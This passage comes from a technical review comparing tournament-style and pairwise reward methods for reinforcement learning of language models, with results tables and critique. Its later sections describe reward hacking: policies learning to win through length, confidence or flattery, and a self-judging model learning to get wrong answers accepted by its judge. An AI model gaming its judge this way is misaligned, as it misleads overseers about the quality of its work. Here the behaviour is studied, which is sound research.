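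The first round decides the sign of every update, because its four winners always take the top four places, which have positive advantages, and its four losers always get negative ones. D and E were seeded next to each other, but E's win in their single match makes E more likely and D less likely.

Relying on one match is risky. If a judge picked the better answer 75% of the time regardless of the gap in quality, the best of eight answers would lose its first match 25% of the time, and training would then make that answer less likely. In a round robin, it would get a negative advantage only if it won three or fewer of its seven matches, which would happen about 7% of the time.

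Seeding reduces the risk by giving strong answers weak first opponents, so their decisive match is usually easy to judge. With a random draw, the second-best answer would meet the best in the first round one time in seven. Even with a perfect judge, it would then finish fifth or lower, and training would make the policy less likely to produce it.

### What the shortcuts cost in quality

Zhang and colleagues compared the designs by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to plan trips, using groups of eight samples. They tested each trained policy on Open-Travel's 250 tasks and scored it by the share of decided comparisons it won against stored answers from stronger models.

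| Design | Matches per group | Win rate on Open-Travel |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 0 | 16.4% |
| Anchor ranking | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded bracket did almost as well as the round robin with half as many matches. It was ahead on two of the five kinds of task, which Zhang and colleagues credit to seeding that filters out noise. Chance is a simpler explanation, because with 250 tasks each win rate has a standard error of about three points, before counting variation between training runs. All five designs clearly beat fine-tuning alone, but the designs can't be reliably ranked from this table.

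Larger groups made a bigger difference. With the seeded bracket, the win rate was 20.8% for groups of two, 32.5% for eight and 41.8% for sixteen. A bracket of sixteen takes 30 matches, about as many as a round robin of eight, and its win rate was 8.9 points higher. So a developer with a fixed budget for judging may do better to sample more answers and compare each one less often. But sampling also takes time and compute, especially for agents that make many tool calls per answer.

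### Tournaments against pointwise scores

The main experiments used the seeded bracket, with groups of sixteen answers for travel and writing and eight for web research. The pointwise baselines were GRPO and GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips updates for whole answers instead of single tokens.

| Reward | Travel: win rate | Research: valid answers | Research: win rate when valid | Writing: average score |
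|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 16.4% | 32% | 16.7% | 72.2 |
| Pointwise, GRPO | 16.4% | 17% | 25.2% | 73.6 |
| Pointwise, GSPO | 17.2% | 21% | 25.2% | 73.0 |
| Seeded tournament | 41.8% | 99% | 64.3% | 80.3 |

On the research tasks, the largest effect was that the tournament policy learned to finish its answers. The other policies often reached the length limit before giving an answer, and their win rates exclude those failures. GRPO's 25.2% win rate is therefore based on only 17 of the 100 tasks.

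The judge for the baselines, however, read only the final answer, so it couldn't assess the quality of the reasoning and tool calls, which the rubrics cover. Zhang and colleagues describe the baselines as fair because they used the same judge model and rubrics. But the tests on travel and research also graded the reasoning, so they favoured the method whose judge had seen the reasoning during training. A pointwise judge that read the reasoning and tool calls as well as the answer would have been the right control.

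The comparison between the five tournament designs is less affected because they all used the same judge and the same evidence, although the differences between them were small. The comparison on writing tasks is also less affected because agents have no tools to call, and the tournament policy still led GRPO by 6.7 points there. On one of the ten writing scores, for long answers to questions, it led by only 0.02 points (79.11 to 79.09).

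Qwen3-Max was both the training judge and one of the two judges for the travel and research tests. The test judges agreed with people 73.9% of the time, which gives the results some support. In a trial on the map service Amap, a business metric for complex travel requests rose from 69% to 80%, but Zhang and colleagues don't define the metric or report a pointwise comparison.

### Repeated tournaments and points

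Repeating the tournament can also make up for an unlucky draw. *Tournament-GRPO* shuffles the eight answers, plays a knockout, and gives an answer one point for each match it wins, then repeats this with new draws and adds up the points. One knockout takes seven calls to the judge and produces scores of 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, for advantages of +2.02, +1.07, +0.12 (twice) and −0.83 (four times). Unlike ArenaRL, a single knockout leaves the first-round losers tied, but later draws can separate them.

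The reward rescales the points so that the lowest total becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

rᵢ = (sᵢ − min s) / (max s − min s)

where sᵢ is the total for answer i. An answer in the required format gets 1 more. If every answer has the right format, the rescaling makes no difference, because GRPO's normalisation would cancel it. Its practical effect is to keep the balance between winning and formatting the same however many tournaments are played. Wang and colleagues' win counts lack this safeguard.

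In another version, the judge reads four answers at once and picks two winners, repeating this until two answers are left. This takes only three calls per tournament, although each call is longer.

In the experiments, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to search the web and write research reports, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. All the methods used the same policy, data, judge and number of steps, so the comparison is cleaner than ArenaRL's. The table covers the two-answer version after one and two epochs (full passes through the training data).

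| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training hours, one epoch | Score, one epoch | Score, two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, average of five versions | 8 or more | 11.5 | 38.98 | 39.79 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| One tournament | 7 | 59.7 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 62.9 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 67.8 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73.1 | 46.33 | 55.04 |

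*Tournament-GRPO* highlights three tournaments, which scored 6.03 points more than all pairs after one epoch with 25% fewer calls and 23.5% less time.

### How reliable are these scores?

The score rose from 42.40 with one tournament to 52.28 with three, then fell to 46.33 with four, even though more repeats should make a ranking more accurate, or at least no worse. After the second epoch, three tournaments had the lowest score of the four settings and four tournaments had the highest. *Tournament-GRPO* attributes such reversals to the changing mix of good and bad answers during training. But each result comes from a single run, so ordinary variation between runs could produce the same pattern.

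Choosing the best of many noisy results also inflates the advantage. The paper tested ten tournament settings, five with groups of two and five with groups of four. They averaged 47.1 after one epoch and 51.8 after two, only about one point above comparing all pairs each time.

The best pointwise method, GDPO, also caught up with all pairs. It normalises the score for each criterion separately, and it rose from 40.61 after one epoch to 50.71 after two, compared with 50.57 for all pairs. This isn't visible in the table's five-version average. GDPO still needs 40 to 56 judge calls for eight answers, because the judge grades one criterion at a time and each prompt has five to seven criteria.

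The same 72-billion-parameter model supplied the training rewards and the main test scores. A different Qwen model also graded policies from the end of the first epoch, using the version that compares four answers at once. With one to four tournaments, these policies scored between 38.6 and 43.1, compared with 35.5 for all pairs and an average of 29.3 for the pointwise methods. This is the best evidence that the tournaments had a real advantage at that stage. But the gaps between settings depended on the grader. One tournament led three by 6.2 points under the original grader, but the two were level under the new one. *Tournament-GRPO* repeated this grading three times and found standard deviations of at most 0.1 for the overall scores, but this doesn't measure how much the results would vary if the policies were retrained.

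On a test of professional medical questions, the two-answer version averaged 51.6 over its four settings and comparing all pairs scored 51.7, while the pointwise methods scored between 48.2 and 50.6. Comparison-based methods also generally beat pointwise scoring with a smaller policy and with another training judge, though those experiments did not include GDPO or all pairs.

### Why calls don't predict hours

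The number of judge calls doesn't explain the training times in *Tournament-GRPO*. Each extra tournament added about 4.5 hours, but roughly 55 hours of training didn't depend on the number of tournaments. Pointwise training took 11.5 hours in total, even though three of its five versions made more calls than four tournaments did. Longer reports, more web searches by the tournament-trained policies, or a slower judging setup could explain much of the gap. The published figures can't separate these causes.

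The rounds of a knockout also have to run in sequence, while a judge with enough hardware can make all 28 round-robin comparisons at once. A round robin can therefore finish sooner than a knockout, even though it uses more calls.

Wang and colleagues make a more basic error about the number of calls. They write that self-competitive ranking needs on the order of m log m, although their own formula, m(m − 1)/2, grows with the square of m. A sorting algorithm could rank the samples in on the order of m log m calls, but their published procedure compares every pair.

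Wang and colleagues also say that using anchors takes fewer calls than comparing all pairs. Comparing m samples with n anchors takes m × n calls, which is fewer only if n is below (m − 1)/2. They call this typical, but their main experiments use eight samples and eight anchors, which takes 64 calls instead of 28. With eight anchors, the method saves calls only when there are at least 18 samples.

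Yet the anchor method was faster in their measurements:

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training hours | AlpacaEval2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative score | 8 | 8.2 | 33.2 |
| Verdict probability | 8 | 10.5 | 35.8 |
| Self-competitive ranking | 28 | 13.2 | 38.7 |
| Anchor-guided ranking | 64 | 10.6 | 39.4 |
| Self-competitive ranking, eight votes | 224 | 15.2 | 40.0 |
| Anchor-guided ranking, eight votes | 512 | 11.8 | 41.3 |

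Part of the explanation is probably that judging overlapped with other work. Wang and colleagues ran eight copies of the judge in parallel and let the policy keep training while the judges worked, so judging added time only when the rest of the system had to wait for it. The extra votes in the anchor method support this reading. They would add 3.36 million judgements over one pass through the 7,500 training prompts, yet training took only 1.2 hours longer. Without overlap, the judges would have had to write nearly 800 reasoned verdicts per second in that extra time.

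Anchors also let judging start earlier, because the judge can compare a sample with its anchors as soon as the policy finishes writing it, while comparing two samples has to wait until both are finished. Differences in answer length between the trained policies could matter too, but Wang and colleagues do not report them.

The reported extra computation for ranking is about 0.5 milliseconds per batch. This can only cover counting wins and ordering the answers, because a language model could not write out its reasoning that quickly. Wall-clock time also understates hardware use, since eight judges running in the background use eight GPUs whether or not they slow down training.

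### The methods in one setup

*RankBuffer* ran most of these methods with the same policy, the same judge and groups of eight answers. It also introduced a method that takes less compute, which keeps an ordered list of earlier answers to each prompt. The judge reads the list and places each new answer in it with a single call. If several new answers land in the same gap, one more call ranks them against each other. The list starts with four answers and grows to between seven and eight on average. The program adds new answers at the ends and in crowded gaps, and removes those that are no longer useful.

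| Reward | Judge calls (thousands) | Judge tokens (millions) | Average over four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, GRPO | 31 | 25 | 53.1 |
| Pointwise, GDPO | 144 | 87 | 48.6 |
| RankBuffer | 37 | 89 | 57.3 |
| Three knockout tournaments | 84 | 157 | 56.8 |
| Seeded single elimination | 101 | 155 | 57.5 |
| Self-competitive ranking | 104 | 201 | 57.7 |
| Anchor-guided ranking | 219 | 201 | 51.6 |

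Four of the five comparison methods finished within a point of each other, so the choice of tournament seems to matter little. With eight answers, the seeded bracket needed about as many calls as comparing all pairs, because ArenaRL judges each of its 14 matches twice while self-competitive ranking judges each of its 28 pairs once. The bracket appears to have an advantage at this size only because ArenaRL counts matches instead of calls. With sixteen answers, it would need 60 calls instead of the 120 needed to compare all pairs.

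RankBuffer reduces token use less than it reduces calls, because every call includes the whole list. It made about a third as many calls as self-competitive ranking but used 44% as many tokens. It used 3.5 times as many tokens as pointwise GRPO. *RankBuffer* reports exactly the same token total for self-competitive and anchor-guided ranking, although the anchor method made twice as many calls. The anchor figure is probably wrong, since another method that compared all pairs used 188 million tokens.

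GDPO, which kept up with all pairs on research reports, did worse than ordinary GRPO here.

Anchor-guided ranking made the most calls and still scored below pointwise GRPO. Its anchors were seven answers per prompt from Nectar, a public dataset of answers by various models, whereas Wang and colleagues drew theirs from a reference policy. The trained policy may have become better than the Nectar anchors. RankBuffer's list also started with Nectar answers, and after one epoch 71% of the entries in its top tenth were new answers that the judge had placed above the best existing one.

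Updating the list raised the average from 55.0 to 57.3 when the list started with Nectar answers. When it started with the policy's own early answers, freezing the list after the first epoch gave a higher average, 56.5 compared with 55.3.

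## What happens when the policy learns to please the judge, or is the judge?

A tournament that uses less compute still rewards whatever the judge favours, so an answer can win comparisons through length or a confident tone without being better. *UniCreative* (2026), a paper on training models to write fiction and other creative text, argues that comparisons reduce this kind of reward hacking, including the wordiness that often develops when models are trained on scores.

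### What cancels in a comparison

A policy earns no extra reward for a trait that all its samples share. If the judge favors flattery but every answer in a group flatters the user, no answer ranks higher for it.

But GRPO gives pointwise scores the same protection by subtracting the group's mean. Ranking also caps the reward from any one extreme score, which may be why win rates reduced the darkening of images in *Pref-GRPO*.

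Neither method protects against a trait that only some samples have. Suppose a share p of the policy's answers has the trait, and these answers win with probability w against equally good answers without it. The win rates are

with the trait: p/2 + (1 − p)w

without the trait: p(1 − w) + (1 − p)/2

and the difference between them is w − ½, whatever p is. If a judge prefers the more confident of two equally good answers 55% of the time, confident answers have a 5-point lead when 1% of the samples are confident, and the same lead when 99% are. Training can therefore spread the trait until almost every answer has it. At that point the trait stops earning anything, but no comparison penalises it either, so it stays.

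### How length can grow without limit

Length is harder to control because an answer can always be longer than the answers it is compared with. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write answers of 270, 300 or 330 words. All the answers are equally good, but the judge picks the longer of two answers 60% of the time. Against the policy's own samples, the 330-word answers win 57% of the time, the 300-word answers 50% and the 270-word answers 43%.

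The update rule from self-play theory, with a step size of 2, then raises the share of long answers from 33% to 38% and lowers the share of short ones to 29%, so the average length grows by 0.9%. If the policy varies its length around the new average, the next update has the same effect.

| Updates | Typical length (words) | Win rate against its own samples | Win rate against the starting policy |
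|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 466 | 50% | 60% |
| 100 | 725 | 50% | 60% |
| 150 | 1,127 | 50% | 60% |

A 300-word answer had an even chance of winning at the start but now loses 60% of the time. The average reward in self-competitive ranking stays at 50% throughout, so it doesn't show this change.

Fixed anchors would stop the growth in this example. Once the typical length passed about 370 words, even the short samples would be longer than every anchor, and extra words would add no reward. This assumes the judge's preference depends only on which answer is longer. If the preference grew with the difference in length, longer answers would keep gaining reward until they beat every anchor.

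### Measurements of length and variety

Jia and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of reward. They trained the same 32-billion-parameter model once on scores and once on comparisons with a random member of the group. The score-trained policy's answers were 45% longer on average, and the passages in which it explained or praised its own work were seven times as long. The comparison-trained policy's answers were only 3% longer than those of an in-house model fine-tuned for writing, and its explanations were less than half as long.

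Greater accuracy does not explain the difference, because the pairwise judge agreed with the human choice less often than the scoring judge did (57.5% versus 64.7% on held-out pairs of creative texts). But the experiment changed several things at once, including the update rule. The scoring judge was trained on about 200,000 preferences and output a number, while the pairwise judge was trained on a filtered set of about 10,000 and wrote out its reasons. The score-trained policy had also started to produce gibberish, so its average length may be a poor guide to the length in a more stable run.

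Pointwise rewards did cause wordiness in *RLMR* (2025). A policy trained only on a writing reward model earned the highest writing rewards of the methods compared, but its answers grew to an average of more than 1,400 tokens and it followed instructions poorly.

Comparisons can also make answers longer. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy to summarise news articles by having it compare its own summaries. The summaries stayed at around 600 tokens with a rule against winning by length, but passed 1,000 within a few iterations when the rule was removed. This is the clearest evidence that comparing answers does not by itself prevent length growth.

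Loss of variety is harder for a judge to detect. When Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling policy on scores, most replies came to begin with "Okay". One such reply is harmless, and the problem appears only across many conversations. A pairwise judge can't detect it either, because it compares just two answers to one prompt. If both begin the same way, the opening favors neither.

Showing the reward model more of the conversation did not solve this. Baldo and colleagues had the policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient and showed the reward model the policy's earlier replies. The reward kept rising while the score on an outside counselling benchmark rose and then fell, as before. Repetition also spread to text the reward model never scored. In the story-writing task, the share of the policy's reasoning that named the prompts' source, an online forum, grew from 1% to 59%.

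Those policies learned from scores, and Jia and colleagues measured length rather than variety, so their results don't show whether comparisons preserve more variety than scores do.

### A policy that judges itself

In SERL, the policy is also the judge. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model writes four answers to a prompt and compares each of the six pairs four times, twice in each order. An answer's reward depends on how often it wins. Ou and colleagues take this approach from Copeland's method, a voting rule from 1951.

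The model also earns a reward for each verdict. The reward is +1 if the verdict's winner finished above its loser in the overall ranking, −1 if it finished below, and 0 if the two tied. The same training process therefore teaches the model both to write and to judge consistently.

The rule against winning by length has two parts. A comparison counts only if the winner's length is within 20% of the loser's. The win is then multiplied by the ratio of the loser's length to the winner's, so a winning answer that is 10% longer than the losing one counts as 0.91 of a win.

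Removing parts of the method lowered the results on AlpacaEval 2, where an outside model does the judging:

| Version | Corrected for length | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.4 | 55.1 |
| Full method | 59.9 | 69.9 |
| No reward for consistent verdicts | 54.5 | 65.5 |
| No reward for winning answers | 51.5 | 55.0 |
| No swapping of the order | 54.0 | 63.3 |

The best of four other self-training methods scored 54.7 after the correction for length. Most of SERL's gain on that measure disappeared without the reward for consistent verdicts. Without order swapping, the judge became biased toward whichever answer came second.

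The gains on stories were less clear. GPT-4o preferred the trained policy's story in both orders for 78 of 300 prompts and the starting model's for 9, with no clear winner for the other 213. The trained policy's stories were also 21% longer despite the length rule, because a limit of 20% per comparison still allows gradual growth.

Consistency is also a weak substitute for accuracy. During training, the average reward for verdicts rose from 0.45 to 0.6. Ou and colleagues interpret 0.6 as about 80% of verdicts agreeing with the overall ranking, but that ranking comes from the same verdicts. A judge that always picked the more confident answer would earn +1 every time, and since equal rewards produce no advantage, training would not correct this bias.

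Ou and colleagues report training curves for only 48 steps. Baldo and colleagues trained for 200 steps, and the decline on their benchmarks became clear only after an initial improvement. Steps aren't directly comparable between the two experiments, but a short run gives a policy less time to learn to exploit its judge's weaknesses.

### Judging only attempts with the same test result

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* gives self-judging a smaller role. Its policy fixes bugs in real software, and automated tests give each attempt a reward of 1 for passing or 0 for failing. In the method, called behavioural self-rewarding, the policy then compares only attempts with the same result, so it can never rank a failing attempt above a passing one.

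The main version compares only failed attempts. The judge looks for signs of progress, such as finding the relevant part of the code or running a check that narrows down the cause. It reads each attempt's actions and their results, but not the reasoning behind them. It also sees a correct fix that the policy did not have while working on the bug.

For each pair, the judge picks a winner and rates its preference as slight, clear or strong. A Bradley-Terry model combines these verdicts into a score for each attempt, with more weight on strong preferences. Attempts near the group's average get no adjustment, and the others gain or lose at most 0.15. A failed attempt can therefore earn at most 0.15, while a passing one earns 1.

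The adjustment stays small because the method uses a leave-one-out advantage and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If all eight attempts fail, the best one has an advantage of at most 0.17, compared with 1 for an attempt that is the only one to pass. Dividing by the standard deviation would have removed much of that difference and made the judge's assessment count almost as much as a test result.

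Self-judging improved the success rate in every setting:

| Policy and training steps | SWE-bench Verified, tests only | With self-judging | SWE-bench-Live, tests only | With self-judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, 270 | 31.0% | 33.2% | 7.1% | 8.7% |
| 14 billion parameters, 400 | 32.1% | 34.7% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| 32 billion parameters, 270 | 34.4% | 35.5% | 7.7% | 8.6% |

Random adjustments of the same size left the smaller policy at 30.9% on SWE-bench Verified, so the content of the verdicts seems to matter. Self-judging took about 20% more time, but extra training doesn't explain the gain, because 270 steps with self-judging beat 400 steps without it. The reported margins of error cover repeated tests of the same trained policy, not repeated training, so the smaller gains are uncertain.

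When the paper's policy judged only its successful attempts, its average success rate rose from 31.0% to 32.0%, but the share of bugs it fixed at least once in three tries fell from 45.0% to 44.0%. Judging only failures raised that share to 46.6%. Ranking successful solutions may have led the policy to repeat a narrower set of approaches, although the one-point drop is only five bugs.

The policy was not a very good judge. Every ten steps, a stronger model, Kimi K2.5, judged 200 of the same pairs. Agreement was generally between 0.6 and 0.7, on a measure where coin tosses would score about 0.5, and it fell somewhat toward the end of training. This is modest agreement, though the paper calls it substantial, so the limit of 0.15 seems sensible.

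Large developers also use model judgements in training. Agnihotri and Kapoor describe Kimi rewards based on them, and Baldo and colleagues list Kimi K2 and K2.5 among the models trained using a judge with written rubrics. The Kimi models show that the approach is practical at a large scale, but neither account isolates how much these rewards help.

### Mistakes that a policy cannot see

If a policy has learned a false claim, it may write the claim in an answer and then accept it when judging. Repeating the comparison, reversing the order of the answers and rewarding consistent verdicts can't correct this, because every verdict relies on the same error.

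Comparing only the policy's own samples removes the simplest form of self-preference, a judge's bias toward its own writing, because every answer has the same author. The judge may still favour the samples most typical of its own style. If the anchors come from another model, the policy's samples could also beat them merely because the judge prefers that style.

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) measured how self-judging can go wrong on a task where a program could check the answers. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and a frozen copy of the model marked each solution correct or incorrect. They tried four prompts for the judge. All four worked early in training, but with three of them the policy eventually learned to get wrong solutions accepted, and its self-awarded reward diverged from its true reward.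 With the most explicit prompt, self-judging worked about as well as the checking program, and both raised performance by roughly 20%.

This judge graded solutions one at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether comparisons are easier or harder to exploit. But the failure would be harder to notice with self-competitive ranking, because the average reward never changes.

A policy can improve even when its judge makes mistakes. When the same model learned to solve simple integrals, its judge accepted about 10% of incorrect solutions and rejected about 10% of correct ones, but the model's accuracy still rose. The judge's errors seem to do the most damage when the policy can learn to cause them.

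### Tying the judge to outside evidence

One remedy is to use a separate, stronger judge. Simonds and colleagues had GPT-4o judge a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to problems from a university integration contest. The model's score rose from 50% to 67%, even though GPT-4o could solve only 42% of the problems itself. A judge can evidently be useful without being the better solver, as long as it can check solutions. GPT-4o was also harder to exploit than the smaller judge and less sensitive to the wording of its prompt. Simonds and colleagues leave open whether future policies will improve at exploiting judges faster than judges improve at detecting exploitation.

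Another remedy is to keep training the judge on human preferences. In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one 7-billion-parameter model on three kinds of task. It solved mathematics and programming problems with known answers, ranked responses that already had a reference ranking, and answered open-ended prompts. For each open-ended prompt, the model read all eight of its answers together and scored each one.

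The model's reward on the ranking task was Kendall's τ, the share of pairs it ordered correctly minus the share it ordered incorrectly. With three responses and one misordered pair, τ is 2/3 − 1/3, or about 0.33. Training left out the open-ended prompts for the first 100 steps so that the model would learn to judge before it had to score its own responses.

The human preference data made a large difference to accuracy on RewardBench, a test of judges:

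| Training data | RewardBench | Safety part |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 65.8 |
| Problems with known answers, self-judged answers | 62.4 | 61.4 |
| Human preferences, self-judged answers | 84.7 | 88.7 |
| Human preferences, problems with known answers | 85.2 | 87.4 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that a model can't become a reliable judge from its own rewards alone, at least when training starts from a base model. The third row suggests that a model can judge itself and still judge well when training also includes human preferences. But their headline score of 85.2 comes from a version that never judged its own open-ended answers.

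The version trained on all three kinds of task scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval, while a policy trained with a separate generative reward model scored 42.2. A shared model can therefore work at least as well as a separate judge of similar size.

Updating the judge only once is less reliable. Baldo and colleagues collected examples of the habits their counselling policy had learned and used them to build about 15,000 new preference pairs. They added these to the original 30,000 and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and a new policy still exploited it, mostly with different habits.

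Corrections during training worked better. Every five steps, a larger model read 32 recent samples from 16 prompts and looked for repeated patterns that the reward model seemed to encourage. It could add one penalty at a time to a list, and a second model checked every new answer against that list. Each match lowered the answer's score by half a point. The corrections raised the final score on the story benchmark from 54.8 to 60.5, and on the counselling benchmark from 3.37 to 3.80.

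The larger model reads answers to several prompts together, so it can detect repetition that a pairwise judge would miss. But it can penalise a pattern only after the policy has started using it.

Outside evaluation can also fail if the outside judge has the same weaknesses as the one used in training. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, the policy that had started to produce gibberish scored higher than any other model they tested on WritingBench, a public benchmark with an AI judge. Their own evaluation model, which closely matched human ratings, gave it one of the lowest scores.

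### Values and safety without a verifier

No program can check whether a reply to a distressed patient is ethical, or whether a refusal is reasonable. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, self-judging without human preferences did the most harm to the model's judgments about safety. After training, its overall accuracy as a judge was 5.2 points higher, but its accuracy on safety was 4.5 points lower. This result comes from one small model and measures how well it judged other answers, not how safely it behaved.

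The counselling experiment measured behaviour more directly, although its policy trained on scores from a separate reward model. On the outside benchmark, the rating for ethical and professional conduct fell from 4.13 at the policy's best checkpoint to 3.98 late in training. Further optimisation against the reward model seems to have slightly weakened a quality that matters for safety. With the evolving penalties, the rating was 4.32 at that stage.

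In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that require judging people's feelings, intentions and preferences. When a 9-billion-parameter policy judged its own answers, it improved by 2.0 to 2.5 points on three benchmarks but lost 2.7 points on a test of recognising humour.

Their alternative makes the judge, a frozen copy of the starting model, look for evidence. If the policy interprets "nice job" as praise in some samples and sarcasm in others, the judge lists observations that would favour each interpretation, such as a tone of voice that contradicts the words for sarcasm. It then checks the recording for them. Each interpretation's score is the share of its supporting observations that the judge finds, minus the share of opposing ones. The interpretation with the highest score earns the reward, regardless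 of how many samples gave it.

This method raised scores on all four benchmarks, by 3.2 to 30.7 points averaged over three training runs. The largest gain was on a test of following a user's stated preferences, where the score rose from 44.7 to 75.4. Plain self-judging scored 46.7 on that test.

The method works when the input contains evidence about which answer is right. But two people may agree on every observable fact and still disagree about whether a refusal was fair, so more observations might not settle the question. The same frozen model also proposes the evidence and checks for it, so it can still miss cues it can't interpret.

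Human judgement is the obvious outside check for such questions, but experts may disagree with each other too. Baldo and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating AI responses, even with a shared, calibrated rubric.
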